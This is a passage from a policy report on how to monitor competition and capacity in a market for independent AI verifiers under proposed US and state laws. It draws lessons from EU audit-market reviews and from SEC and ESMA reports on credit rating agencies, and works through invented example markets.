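A public assessor would be a monopoly, but it wouldn't need to please developers to stay in business. It could also use secret intelligence about who might misuse a model. However, it would be slow to hire and exposed to political pressure, and a developer that disagreed with its finding might have no other assessor to turn to.

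Moving the assessments to a public body could also leave only one private compliance auditor. In the invented market, the assessments bring in half of the $30 million, and the remaining $15 million would support only one private verifier. The government could avoid this by paying private organisations to do some of the testing, as long as they didn't all depend on the same contract.

For the next few years, the most likely path seems to be that accounting firms enter the market through compliance audits, because the Illinois compliance audit is the only one that an American law already requires. Specialists could still do the technical parts as subcontractors, which would make them important to the audits even if they rarely led them.

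### What would happen if a verifier had to stop work?

One way to test whether a market depends too much on one verifier is to imagine removing each verifier in turn and count how many developers couldn't find another.

Suppose six developers need a verifier. W and X audit two each, Y and Z audit one each, and only X has room for one more client:

| Verifier removed | Clients that need a new one | Places available elsewhere | Developers left with none |
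|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| X | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Z | 1 | 1 | 0 |

W and X have the same market share, but losing X does more damage because the only spare place goes with it.

If W loses its licence, X can take at most one of W's two clients, so at least one developer is left without a verifier. If X has a conflict of interest with both clients, neither has a verifier.

The regulator could help one of those two developers by moving Y's client to X. Y could then take one of W's clients, provided Y had no conflict of interest. But Y's current client would have to switch verifiers even though Y had done nothing wrong, and one developer would still have no verifier because the three remaining verifiers can handle only five clients in total.

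Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act has no grace period for a developer whose IVO loses its licence, though the Under Secretary's rules might create one. Without one, the regulator would have to choose between punishing a developer for its verifier's failure and leaving a bad verifier in place.

Changing verifiers would be quicker if the new one could use some of the old one's evidence. amuse on X wants Congress to decide when a developer may take valid evidence to another assessor instead of repeating a year of work. That would be much more useful when a verifier closed for lack of money than when it lost its licence for careless work, because its evidence would then be in doubt.

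Spare capacity would solve more of the problem, but verifiers are unlikely to keep enough staff in reserve unless the government or the developers pay them to. In the earlier example, two verifiers each had $1.25 million a year left after their fixed costs. If one of them kept five specialists free for emergencies at $300,000 each, it would spend $1.5 million and make a loss.

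## How do governments already review markets for auditors and rating agencies?

Three laws already require regulators to keep reporting on markets in which private firms check other companies. The European Union (EU) monitors company auditors, the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reports on credit rating agencies, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which supervises rating agencies in the EU, calculates their market shares. All three reviews have found a few firms doing most of the work, and it is hard to show that any of them has changed this. They differ a lot in what they measure and how quickly they publish it:

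| | EU audit monitoring | SEC report | ESMA calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How often** | At least every three years | Yearly | Yearly |
| **Where the data come from** | National regulators | Rating agencies' filings | Rating agencies' audited accounts |
| **Main measure of size** | Revenue and number of audits | Ratings outstanding | Revenue in the EU |
| **Age of the newest full-year data** | Just over two years | About a year | About a year |
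| **Does it cover quality?** | Yes, through inspections | Only whether agencies follow the rules | No |

### The EU's reports on company auditors

Article 27 of EU Regulation 537/2014 requires each national audit regulator to report on its country's market for audits of "public-interest entities", which are mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. The European Competition Network, which links the EU's competition authorities, must also report on the market for these audits. The European Commission then combines their findings into a joint report.

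Article 27, as published on Better Regulation, requires regulators to assess market concentration, both overall and in particular industries, and the work of audit committees. They must also consider whether repeated poor work could bring down an audit firm and disrupt the supply of audits. This makes the article broader than most market reviews, because it covers the danger a bad auditor poses to the whole market as well as to its own clients.

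Audit firms supply much of the data. Under Article 14 of the same regulation, they must give their national regulator a yearly list of their public-interest clients and what each one paid, with audit fees separate from fees for other services. The regulator can use this list to calculate market shares by number of clients or by revenue, and to see which auditors also sell other services to the clients they audit. Regulators get evidence on audit quality from their inspections.

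The European Commission has published three reports on the EU audit market. The most recent, the *Joint Report on developments in the EU market for statutory audit services*, came out on 5 March 2024 and covers 2019 to 2021. A committee of national audit regulators prepared it and included a survey and a count of how many auditors bid for each job. The report found that the number of auditors was gradually falling and that concentration was still high, according to the notice *Report of the European Commission on developments in the EU market*.

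The European Commission's *Closing keynote speech* (2025) at an accounting event put the 2021 market for these audits at around €30 billion. Firms that audit public-interest entities earned an average of 67 per cent of their revenue from other services. The speaker said this could raise concerns about independence and that the Commission would be "watching closely".

The first report, from 2017, shows how gaps in national data can weaken a review. The Big Four had more than 80 per cent of the revenue in 15 of 21 countries, according to The Accountant, but that figure leaves out a quarter of the 28 countries then in the EU. The Commission also said it had too little evidence to judge how well auditors were competing.

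The Accountant reported that the EU's new audit rules had not yet reduced concentration. But the report's data came mostly from 2015, before the rules took effect in June 2016, according to the European Parliament's *Statutory audit of public-interest entities* (2017). The report could therefore only provide a baseline for later comparisons.

Even those comparisons are difficult, because the United Kingdom left the EU in 2020 and had accounted for more than half of the market's revenue in the first report, according to the FRC's *EC report on monitoring progress of the EU audit reform* (2017). EU-wide shares for 2015 and 2021 therefore describe very different markets, unless someone removes the British audits from the earlier figure.

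The EU has not adopted new rules to reduce concentration since the reports began. The reports have given regulators a shared set of figures, but in 2025, eight years after the first report, the Commission still planned to keep monitoring.

### The SEC's reports on credit rating agencies

The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 requires the SEC to report every year to one committee in each chamber of Congress. The report must list the agencies that applied for registration, describe how the SEC acted on each application, and give the SEC's views on competition, transparency and conflicts of interest. Another provision requires SEC staff to examine every registered agency at least once a year and publish a summary of their findings.

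The SEC has published 18 of these reports since June 2008 (SEC, *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*), most recently in April 2026. According to the previous edition (SEC, 2025), ten agencies were registered at the end of 2024, and no others applied that year.

Rating agencies have to supply the data to the SEC as a condition of registration. Within 90 days of the end of each year, they must file the number of ratings they have outstanding in each of five categories. They also report how many analysts they employ. Anyone can read these filings. Their financial reports to the SEC are confidential, so the SEC publishes revenue shares only for groups of large, medium and small agencies.

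#### How the unit changes the picture

S&P, Moody's and Fitch are the three large agencies. Their combined share ranges from 59 to 94 per cent, depending on what the SEC counts:

| What the SEC counted, 2023 | Share of the three largest agencies |
|---|---|
| All ratings outstanding | 94.2% |
| Revenue | 91.9% |
| Credit analysts | 80.8% |
| Ratings outstanding, without government debt | 78.6% |
| Ratings of asset-backed securities | 67.2% |
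| Ratings of insurance companies | 58.6% |

Including government debt changes measured concentration the most. American states, towns and public bodies issue so many bonds that government securities make up 77 per cent of all outstanding ratings, and the three large agencies hold almost 99 per cent of those. The HHI is about 3,670 for all ratings but only about 2,300 without government debt. Both scores are above the merger guidelines' threshold of 1,800, but the lower one indicates noticeably more competition.

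The overall figure also doesn't show where specialist agencies have a large share. A.M. Best has 0.4 per cent of all ratings but a third of those for insurance companies, more than any other agency, so insurers have an option that towns issuing bonds don't.

Egan-Jones, a small agency that wants to expand, argued in a March press release (Egan-Jones, 2026) that the market would look even more concentrated if measured by revenue instead of number of ratings, because S&P and Moody's typically charge more than other agencies. The SEC's figures only partly support this. The three large agencies have a slightly smaller share of revenue than of all ratings, but a much larger share of revenue than of ratings excluding government debt. The SEC's report can't be used to check the claim for S&P and Moody's alone, because it gives their 2023 revenue ($3.3 billion and $2.9 billion, from their parent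 companies' accounts) but no total for all the agencies.

The staffing figures suggest that the smaller agencies are growing. Their share of analysts rose from 11 per cent in 2014 to 19 per cent in the latest filings. They also have more than two and a half times as many analysts per dollar of revenue as the large agencies. They may be charging less, or hiring before the work arrives. Either way, revenue alone would understate how much rating work they could do.

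Agencies' shares of outstanding ratings change slowly because many of those ratings are years old. The SEC therefore also uses a commercial database to show who rated new asset-backed deals. The agency DBRS rated nine of the 25 new "conduit" deals (bonds backed by pools of commercial mortgages) in 2022 and none of the 26 in 2023. Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA) rated all 26, although it had only 1.4 per cent of all outstanding ratings. The three large agencies' share of all outstanding ratings barely changed between the two years.

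Agencies' shares of new deals add up to far more than 100 per cent because several agencies usually rate the same deal. The database also credits an agency with a whole deal even if it rated only the safest part.

An opinion piece in the newsletter Open Banker objects to counting ratings. An agency that rates every bond from one company counts as much as one that rates the same number of bonds from many companies, so the count can make competition look stronger than it is. The author would prefer to count the issuers each agency covers.

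Rating agencies also decide which category a rating belongs in. The number of asset-backed ratings at DBRS rose sharply in 2023, mainly because it had moved some ratings into that category from the government category. Its total number of ratings rose by only 1.3 per cent. The SEC explained the change, but a reader who saw only the chart would have thought DBRS was taking business from its rivals.

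The SEC has also changed its measures. Its 2018 edition (SEC, 2018) charted the inverse of the HHI for each category. The inverse is 10,000 divided by the HHI, which equals the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same HHI. The January 2025 edition has no such chart, but its figures give an inverse of 2.7 for all ratings and 4.4 without government debt.

#### What keeps small agencies small

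The SEC reports that rating agencies still face barriers to entry, and the main one is that investors prefer agencies they know. Many pension plans and investment funds have guidelines that name the agencies whose ratings they accept. A company that hires an agency not named in these guidelines may find its bonds harder to sell, so the agency can't easily build the record that would get it named.

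The SEC's rules can also hold small agencies back. One rule bars an agency from rating a client that provides 10 per cent or more of its yearly revenue. In March 2026 the SEC refused Egan-Jones a temporary exemption after a client asked for an unusually large number of ratings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026).

The rule has a good purpose, since an agency would find it hard to risk losing a client that provides a tenth of its revenue. But the limit rises with the agency's revenue. An agency with revenue of $20 million reaches it with a $2 million client, while one with revenue of $3 billion could earn almost $300 million from a single client.

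Specialist AI verifiers would struggle to meet a similar rule. A verifier needs at least 11 paying clients to keep each of them below 10 per cent of its revenue, and the American laws and bills may cover only five to twelve developers. A Big Four accounting firm would comply easily because it has thousands of other clients.

Egan-Jones also applied to resume rating asset-backed and government securities. The SEC declined on 12 August, according to Egan-Jones (2026), but the company still expects to resolve the regulator's concerns. The company wants the business, so its complaints aren't neutral evidence that the SEC is too strict.

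#### What the reports have changed

The large agencies' share of outstanding ratings fell from 98.8 per cent in 2007 to 94.2 per cent in 2023. It's hard to know whether the reports contributed to this, because registration also opened in 2007, the financial crisis damaged the large agencies' reputations, and new types of securities gave DBRS and KBRA a chance to enter the market.

The yearly examinations have had clearer effects. SEC staff found that a small agency's performance measure encouraged analysts to produce ratings as quickly as possible, regardless of quality. The agency dropped the measure after staff objected, though staff still saw weaknesses a year later. In another case, staff raised a problem with a small agency in 2022, and the agency had not properly fixed it by 2024. The SEC doesn't name the agencies in these summaries, so a company choosing one can't tell which to avoid.

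The law forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them, and its staff don't assess the quality of ratings. The SEC's reviews therefore don't show whether an agency is winning work because its ratings are accurate or because they are generous. Becker and Milbourn had to compare ratings with later defaults to find out how Fitch's growth had affected the quality of ratings.

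This omission matters most for private ratings, which only the issuer and selected investors can see. Insurers use these ratings to calculate how much capital they must hold, so a higher rating can save them money. According to the insurance regulators' association, cited by the SEC, small and medium agencies issue more than 80 per cent of the private ratings on insurers' investments. They may have gained some of that share because insurers shop for favourable ratings.

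### Europe's rule in favour of small agencies

The EU bases a legal duty on rating agencies' market shares. Since 2013, Article 8d of its regulation on rating agencies has required any issuer that plans to hire two or more agencies to consider at least one with no more than 10 per cent of the EU market. The issuer can still hire only larger agencies, but it must document that decision.

ESMA publishes the agencies' market shares every year so that issuers know which agencies count as small. It calculates the shares from each agency's audited revenue in the EU, including revenue from related services such as market forecasts, and combines agencies that belong to the same group. It also lists the types of rating each agency can provide. National regulators enforce the duty.

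ESMA's *CRA Market Share Report* (2025) uses accounts for 2024. It lists 19 agencies or groups, only three of them above the 10 per cent line:

| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| S&P | 47.8% | 50.4% |
| Moody's | 30.6% | 29.6% |
| Fitch | 11.9% | 11.8% |
| The 16 small agencies together | 9.7% | 8.1% |
| **HHI** | **3,374** | **3,568** |

S&P's market share rose by 2.6 percentage points in a year, more than the entire share of DBRS, the largest of the small agencies. Thirteen of the 16 small agencies lost share.

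One year of data is weak evidence, but the longer record is no more encouraging. ESMA's *The market for small credit rating agencies in the EU* (2021) reported that the three largest agencies had held more than 90 per cent of the market for years, although legislators had set out to support small agencies a decade earlier. The largest three now hold 91.9 per cent. There is no sign that the rule has reduced their share, though small agencies might have held even less of the market without it.

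The latest fall may have a harmless explanation. Companies issued much more debt in 2024, and revenue at S&P and Moody's rose by around a third in the first half of the year, according to the SEC. An agency that rates little new debt would lose share in a boom even if it kept every client. But Moody's also lost share in the EU, so the boom can't fully explain the fall.

The rule is weak because an issuer can comply by considering a small agency and recording that it chose another. ESMA offers a standard form for this, but issuers don't have to use it. The yearly report doesn't show how many issuers considered, hired or turned down a small agency, so readers can't tell whether issuers ignore the rule or consider small agencies and find them unsuitable.

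The 10 per cent threshold also groups new agencies with established foreign ones. A.M. Best, the leading rater of American insurance companies, counts as small because it has 0.4 per cent of the EU market. The rule is meant to bring in new competitors, but it may mostly help established agencies from abroad.

ESMA also publishes the percentage of rated bonds and similar instruments that each agency covers, and a small agency can look much larger by this measure. The German agency Scope has only 1.2 per cent of revenue, but it rates 33 per cent of the instruments from non-financial companies and 40 per cent of those from governments and public bodies, well ahead of Fitch in both. These figures include ratings that no issuer asked for, so wide coverage doesn't necessarily bring in money. Scope's share of revenue fell by a third in the latest edition.

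The two measures are much more informative together than alone. Scope evidently can rate a large part of the market, so a lack of capacity is probably not the main reason it earns so little. A regulator that wanted to help would do better to look at which agencies investors accept.

### What a one-off study can do

The VET AI Act, a Senate bill from the Democrat John Hickenlooper and the Republican Shelley Moore Capito, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) study the AI assurance market once. NIST, a federal agency that develops technical standards, would look at what assurance providers can do, which methods they use, what facilities and resources they need, and how much demand there is. The bill would also have NIST write voluntary guidelines for assurance, and would set up a committee to recommend qualifications for the people who provide it.

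NIST could include the specialist testers and compliance auditors that the FRONTIER Act's yearly report would leave out, as well as the firms that check ordinary business software. It could also find out whether there are enough secure facilities before any law required developers to use them.

A single study works well for questions that take months of interviews, which would be too expensive to repeat every year. GAO's 2003 study of company auditing, for example, reconstructed how eight large firms became four. But only GAO's second study, five years later, showed that the Big Four were giving up small clients while keeping nearly all the large ones.

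AI verification is changing much faster than company auditing did. A NIST study based on interviews from early 2026 would not have included OpenAI's four contracts with evaluators in November. The UK government's 2024 survey of AI assurance firms is already out of date for the same reason. A one-off study could provide the definitions and the first set of figures, but someone would have to keep collecting new figures.

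### Habits worth copying and faults to avoid

The most useful practice is to require firms by law to report the figures themselves on a fixed date. The SEC can count every registered agency's ratings because agencies must file them to stay registered. The European Commission, by contrast, depends on what national regulators send it, and its 2017 figure for the Big Four covered only three quarters of EU member states.

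Publishing the underlying numbers is nearly as valuable. The SEC no longer charts the inverse HHI, but anyone can still calculate it because the SEC publishes each agency's count for every category. Nobody can calculate it for revenue, because the SEC gives revenue shares only for groups of agencies and individual figures only for a few agencies with listed parent companies.

The SEC also reports whether rating agencies have addressed its earlier recommendations, though it doesn't name the agencies. The market sections of all three reviews would be stronger if they followed up on competition problems in the same way. For example, a regulator that had identified a barrier to entry could report a year later whether anyone had tried to lower it.

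Regulators usually take too little care over changes in definitions. When a country leaves the market or an agency reclassifies thousands of ratings, the regulator should recalculate the older figures on the new basis. A footnote explains the jump to careful readers, but the old and new figures still aren't comparable.

The most serious fault is that none of the three laws sets a level of concentration at which a regulator must propose a remedy or explain why it won't. In December 2012 the SEC sent Congress a study of a system in which an outside body would assign agencies to rate certain securities, which would have stopped issuers from shopping for a rating. Issuers still choose their own agencies, and the yearly reports have continued to describe many of the same barriers.

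Doing nothing can be the right decision. Becker and Milbourn's results suggest that more competition might have made ratings worse. GAO also recommended no action on company auditors in 2008, but it reviewed the main proposals and explained what was wrong with each. That explanation is more useful to Congress than a promise to keep watching, because Congress can disagree with the reasoning.

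## What should a regular review of AI verifiers collect and publish?

A regular review of AI verifiers should collect about twelve figures, most of which would have to come from a yearly return that verifiers file to keep their licences. The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House, would order the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to report on the market every year but wouldn't let it demand records from verifiers. California's new laws would produce a list of verifiers but almost no information about how much work each one does.

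### Twelve figures to collect

Reviewers should calculate these figures separately for compliance audits, adequacy assessments and capability tests, because a developer can't use one in place of another:

| Subject | Indicator | Formula | Source | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | Licensed and active verifiers | Licences in force on 31 December; verifiers that worked on at least one engagement that year | Licensing agency, verifiers' returns | Yearly |
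| Supply | Entry and exit | Verifiers that began their first engagement; verifiers that closed, withdrew or lost a licence | Licensing agency, returns | Yearly |
| Shares | HHI by staff hours | Sum of squared percentage shares, next to the lowest score possible with the same developers | Returns | Yearly |
| Choice | Effective choice | For each developer, the number of verifiers with the skill, hours and independence to do its work | Returns, interviews with developers | Yearly |
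| Capacity | Capacity ratio | Hours verifiers could work next year ÷ hours developers will need | Returns, developers | Twice a year |
| Capacity | Removal test | Developers that would have no verifier if the largest one closed | Returns | Yearly |
| Capacity | Waiting time | Median days from a developer's request to the start of work | Developers | Twice a year |
| Barriers | Licensing time | Median days since a complete application, counting those still pending | Licensing agency | Quarterly |
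| Barriers | Newcomers' share | New engagements won by verifiers with no earlier frontier client ÷ all new engagements | Returns | Yearly |
| Independence | Largest client's share of income | Fees and free computing from the largest client ÷ total income and free computing | Returns | Yearly |
| Quality | Missed problems | Serious problems that only a repeat team found ÷ all that either team found | Repeat assessments | Yearly |
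| Quality | Later reversals | Reports whose main conclusion turned out not to hold within 12 months ÷ all reports | Verifiers' follow-up reports, incident reports | Yearly |

The median licensing time should include pending applications as well as decided ones. Suppose seven organisations apply for a licence. The government decides five of the applications after 90, 100, 120, 150 and 160 days, and the other two are still pending after 250. The median is 120 days for the five decisions but 150 for all seven applications. If the government left out pending applications, it could make licensing look faster by never deciding the difficult ones.

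The income figure includes free computing so that it also covers verifiers that, like METR, charge developers nothing. If a verifier received $8 million from donors and $2 million worth of free computing from one developer, that developer would account for 20 per cent of its income. If the computing were not counted, the figure would be zero.

To measure missed problems, a second team repeats an assessment without seeing the first team's findings. Suppose that across two repeated assessments, the original teams found 17 serious problems and the repeat teams found 16, including 13 that the original teams had also found. Together they found 20 different problems, so the original teams missed at least three, or 15 per cent.

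There may be other problems that neither set of teams found. The original teams found 13 of the repeat teams' 16 problems, or 81 per cent. If they also found 81 per cent of all problems, the true total was about 21. The true number is probably higher, because two teams tend to find the same obvious problems and overlook the same hard ones.

### What GAO could demand to see

GAO has strong rights to see government agencies' records. An agency has 20 days to respond to a written request for a record. If it still withholds the record, GAO can report this to the President and Congress, and can go to court 20 days later, according to the U.S. Code's *§ 716. Availability of information and inspection of records*. GAO has described refusals as fairly rare, although some agencies' long-standing procedures still hinder its access.

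GAO's rights over private firms are much weaker. It can subpoena a firm's records only if another law or the firm's agreement already gives it access to them. Section 7 of the FRONTIER Act, in the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, requires GAO to write the market report but gives it no such access.

GAO could still survey verifiers. When it studied company auditors, its 2007 survey of public companies got a weighted response rate of 73 per cent (GAO). That rate was good enough with hundreds of companies, but in a market with four verifiers, the survey could miss most of the work if one refused to respond.

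A survey of developers would be more useful, because some of the facts are about what developers think. For example, Treasury & Risk's *GAO Says Four Accounting Firms Is Enough* (2008) reported that 82 per cent of large American companies thought they could choose from three or fewer auditors, which a register of auditors would not have shown.

GAO's best source for everything else is the Department of Commerce. The Under Secretary who licensed the IVOs would hold their applications, their assessment reports and the developers' responses, which must name the IVO and its lead assessor. GAO could demand all of these. The FRONTIER Act exempts the assessment material from freedom-of-information requests, but not from GAO's demands. An agency can use a statute to withhold a record from GAO only if the statute specifically exempts that record from disclosure to the Comptroller General, who heads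 GAO.

Commerce and GAO might disagree over access to incident reports, which the review would need for its quality figures. The bill directs the Under Secretary to limit access to personnel "with a specific need to know". Commerce could cite that clause to refuse GAO, but the clause doesn't mention the Comptroller General, so GAO would have the better case. GAO would have more trouble getting records about foreign intelligence activities, because it can't sue for them if the President has designated the activities as foreign intelligence.

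The larger problem is that GAO can't get data from Commerce that Commerce never collected. The Under Secretary could ask an IVO for the materials supporting an assessment, but these might not include its invoices or records of its spare capacity and the clients it had turned away.

Congress could solve this by giving GAO direct access, as it has for other private companies. During the pandemic, it let GAO see the records of private organisations that received federal help and interview their staff (U.S. Code, *General Duties and Powers*, 2023). That clause would be a poor model because it tied access to federal money, whereas developers would pay most verifiers.

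An energy law from the 1970s is a closer match. It let GAO request records, including those on costs and industry structure, from any company involved in energy supply, whether or not the company received federal funds (U.S. Code's *15 USC 771*). If a company refused, GAO could issue a subpoena only after a congressional committee passed a resolution naming the company and explaining why the information was necessary. GAO couldn't publish trade secrets, but had to give them to congressional committees that asked. A similar clause in section 7 would make refusal risky for a verifier, without letting GAO search its files at will.

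### A yearly return as a licence condition

The Under Secretary could collect most of the figures under the bill as written. Section 3(c) requires the licensing rules to make IVOs report their funding sources and how they generate revenue, which covers the income figures. It also allows any other rules "reasonably necessary" to administer the licensing system.

The Under Secretary's authority to require data on hours and spare capacity would depend on that second, vaguer clause, so an IVO might challenge the requirement. The Under Secretary could reasonably reply that the deadline for hiring an IVO depends on when the government first licenses one with capacity, and the government can't establish that date without asking IVOs about their capacity.

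The return could be short. For each engagement, the IVO would give:

- the developer, the type of work and the start and end dates;
- the hours its own staff worked, and the name and hours of each subcontractor;
- the fee, and the value of any free computing.

For the organisation as a whole, each verifier would report its total income, its spare hours in each speciality for the next year, the lead assessors who had joined or left, and the number of staff kept off each developer's work by conflicts of interest. It would also list the requests it had turned down and why.

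The Under Secretary should check these answers against what developers say, which the bill also allows. A developer must send the Under Secretary a report on each assessment within 30 days of receiving it, and regulations can add questions to that report. The developer could state which IVOs it had approached and how long it would have had to wait for each. If an IVO claimed 10,000 spare hours but had turned away three developers, the reviewer would know to ask why.

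Compliance auditors wouldn't need a federal licence, so the government couldn't require them to submit data as a condition of holding one. Reviewers could still count the audits, since developers would have to publish a redacted copy of each report within 30 days of receiving it. The reports would name the people involved but wouldn't have to state hours or fees. The Under Secretary may set the format of these reports and could try adding a cover sheet that asks for hours and fees. A developer might object that this goes beyond format, so Congress would do better to require the figures explicitly.

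The New York State Assembly's bill would make this easier. Under it, the state office could require accredited verifiers to do anything it thought reasonably necessary to protect the quality or independence of their work, so it could demand a yearly return starting in 2029, when accreditation becomes compulsory. Until then, reviewers would have only the public summary that a verifier must release within 60 days of finishing its report.

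Commerce should collect the returns and GAO should analyse them. GAO acknowledges in its protocols for working with agencies that its resources are finite, and it would waste them by collecting invoices every year. GAO would also be a more credible critic of slow licensing than the department that issues the licences.

### What California's laws would show

California will collect information about verifiers under two laws, but neither requires them to report how much work they do or for whom.

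Under SB 813, an IVO's yearly report must describe its methods, relevant funding changes, any changes to the information in its application, and any governance changes that affect its independence. The IVO can redact trade secrets and security information if it explains why. The first report can come no sooner than 12 months after designation, according to the final text on GovBuddy, so an IVO designated in July 2028 wouldn't report before July 2029.

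AB 1405's public register adds more names and some basic facts. Each auditor must supply its services, its certifications, the laws it audits against and its standard operating procedure, including the standards it applies and the basis for any claims about its accuracy. It has 90 days to report a significant change, according to CalMatters. A reviewer could use the register to count auditors and, by saving a copy every year, track entry and exit. The count would have gaps, because an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities but doesn't audit compliance with state law might not have to register.

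With both laws in full operation, a reviewer still couldn't calculate:

- any verifier's market share, whether in engagements, hours or fees;
- how much of a verifier's income came from its largest client;
- how many verifiers a particular developer could hire;
- verifiers' capacity, or how long developers waited for them;
- how many problems verifiers missed.

Most of the missing facts will be in auditors' files, but AB 1405 expressly lets the state obtain information from an auditor only when someone has alleged a violation.

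California could fill much of the gap through its application form. SB 813 lets the state decide what an applicant must submit, and each IVO then has to report changes to that information every year. Requiring applicants to list their current clients, staff numbers and spare hours would therefore give the state yearly updates on all three. AB 1405 lists its registration questions in the statute itself, so adding a question about clients would probably take an amendment.

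California's reporting rules could probably remain in force even under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, because that version stops states from imposing certain new obligations on AI developers, and a yearly return would be an obligation on auditors.

### Publishing figures when there are only a few verifiers

If there are only two verifiers, each can subtract its own figure from a published total to find the other's. If the total is 40,000 hours, for example, a verifier that worked 24,000 knows its rival worked 16,000. A verifier that also knew its only rival had no spare staff could raise its fees without much fear of losing clients.

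Even with three verifiers, each can use a published HHI to work out the other two's shares. Suppose that Alder, Birch and Cedar have 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the hours, so that the HHI is 4,600. Alder knows its own share, so it knows that its rivals' shares add up to 40 and that the squares of those shares add up to 4,600 − 3,600 = 1,000. Only 30 and 10 fit both totals. If Alder also knew that Birch had more clients than Cedar, it could easily guess which share was Birch's.

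The government could publish ranges instead. If it reported only that the HHI was between 4,000 and 5,000, Alder could work out only that its larger rival's share was between 20 and 37 per cent. But ranges still reveal when a firm crosses a boundary. If a verifier's income moves from the "$5 million to $10 million" group to the next one, its competitors learn that it has passed $10 million.

Another option is to publish exact figures after three years. By then, rivals could learn little about a verifier's next bid from its hours and fees, unless it still had the same client on similar terms. Researchers could use the figures to check the review's calculations. However, Congress could not rely on three-year-old figures in a market that changes this quickly.

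A confidential annex would give Congress the exact figures immediately. GAO has to protect a record as strictly as the agency that supplied it, but the law on its access doesn't allow anyone to withhold information from Congress. GAO already works this way with banks, since the U.S. Code forbids it to identify an open bank publicly but doesn't limit what it tells the responsible committees. For tax records, GAO has to name each employee who may see information about particular taxpayers and renew the list at least every six months. It could keep a similar list for verifiers' accounts.

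The weakness of an annex is that outsiders can't check it. The government should therefore use it only for facts that would do harm if competitors saw them:

| Information | Published at once | Published after three years | Confidential annex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which verifier each developer hired | Exact | – | – |
| Hours, fees and income | Ranges | Exact | Exact |
| Effective choice | Number of developers with one, two or more options | Each developer's figure | Each developer's figure, with reasons |
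| Spare capacity | Total, in a range | Each verifier's figure | Each verifier's figure |
| Results of repeat assessments | Each verifier's results, without security details | – | Full results |

A review has little reason to withhold who hired whom, since developers would already have to publish versions of their audit and assessment reports. Data on effective choice, meaning how many verifiers a developer could actually hire, are more sensitive. If a review announced that the largest developer had only one possible verifier, that verifier would learn that it could charge almost any price and that the regulator would find it very hard to revoke its licence.

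Verifiers would probably object most to publishing their repeat results by name. But a developer or insurer that wants a careful verifier can't choose one from anonymous results.

Section 8, on emergency orders against dangerous models, expressly allows a classified annex in notices to Congress, but section 7 doesn't mention an annex. Adding a similar sentence to section 7 would avoid an argument over whether GAO may put part of its report in an annex.

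### A first-year review of an invented market

In this invented market, the government has licensed a fourth IVO, Damson, which has no clients yet. Five very large developers each need one IVO for adequacy assessments:

| IVO | Developers (hours each needed) | Hours worked | Spare hours next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1 (14,000) and 2 (10,000) | 24,000 | 2,000 |
| Birch | 3 (7,000) and 4 (5,000) | 12,000 | 3,000 |
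| Cedar | 5 (4,000) | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Damson | None | 0 | 26,000 |

The first review reports these results:

| Indicator | Result |
|---|---|
| Licensed and active IVOs | 4 licensed, 3 active |
| Entry and exit | 3 entered, none left |
| HHI by staff hours | 4,600 (lowest possible: 2,413) |
| Effective choice | 2 for every developer |
| Capacity ratio | 1.8 |
| Removal test | No developer would lack an IVO if Alder closed |
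| Waiting time | 45 days |
| Licensing time | 150 days |
| Newcomers' share | 1 of 5 engagements |
| Largest client's share of income | Alder 40%, Birch 35%, Cedar 85% |
| Missed problems | 3 of 20, from two repeat assessments |
| Later reversals | 3 of 10 reports |

The last figure looks alarming because almost a third of the IVOs' reports, two for each client, reached a main conclusion that didn't hold for a year. All three reversals came from Alder, the market leader, so a journalist might reasonably conclude that Alder was careless.

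An analyst would read the reports behind the number. Under section 5(i) of the FRONTIER Act, an IVO has seven days to file a supplemental report once it determines that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid. The report must describe the information that led to this determination. Suppose that in each case the developer had given its model a new ability after Alder's first report, such as running programs without supervision, and Alder noticed the change before it caused any harm. Alder's original findings would then have been correct at the time.

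Three reversals of this kind are evidence that Alder was still watching its clients between reports. It would be more worrying if developers changed their models every month and no IVO ever revised a conclusion. The analyst would judge Alder differently if the weakness had already existed when Alder wrote its first report, because Alder would have missed it. The review should therefore count reversals caused by new weaknesses separately from those caused by missed ones.

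The reviewers' removal test misses a risk because it counts only spare hours. Alder's two clients need 24,000 hours and Damson has 26,000 to spare, so by that measure Damson could take them both. But an IVO has to name its subcontractors in its licence application, and Damson's application says that Alder's staff carry out all its hacking tests. If Alder closed, Damson couldn't finish any assessments. Birch and Cedar have only 4,000 spare hours between them, so developers 1 and 2 would both be left without an IVO.

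The capacity ratio and effective choice have the same flaw. Most of the spare hours belong to Damson, and developer 1 would still depend on Alder's testers if it moved to Damson. The cheapest remedy is for Damson to hire its own hacking specialists or find a second subcontractor. Licensing a fifth IVO would not help developers 1 and 2 if the new IVO also relied on Alder.

The HHI would probably get more attention than it deserves. It is far above the level at which American competition agencies call a market highly concentrated, but more than half of it comes from there being only five developers, which differ in size.

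Cedar's reliance on one client is a concern, since it would lose 85 per cent of its income if developer 5 left. But Cedar is also the only newcomer to win any work, so a strict limit on income from one client would drive out the newcomer the government most wants to keep. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to check an IVO's findings, and should start with Cedar's.

The two repeat assessments are too few to rank the IVOs, but if the government repeated two assessments each year, it would have ten after five years.

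### What the findings could lead to

GAO can only recommend changes, so someone else would have to make them. Four responses seem most likely to be useful:

| Finding | Response | Who could make it |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants wait many months for a licence | Faster licensing | The Under Secretary |
| Verifiers repeat the same application in several states | Recognition of other states' licences | State agencies |
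| Developers would have no verifier if one closed | A plan for a failed verifier | The Under Secretary |
| No private verifier can do a particular job | Public assessment | Congress |

To speed up licensing, the Under Secretary could set a deadline for decisions and use the expert panels that the bill provides for.

Recognition would work better between states than between a state and the federal government. New York could accept that an IVO designated by California has already proved its expertise, and check only what California hadn't. The Under Secretary couldn't simply accept California's designation, because the federal independence test is stricter.

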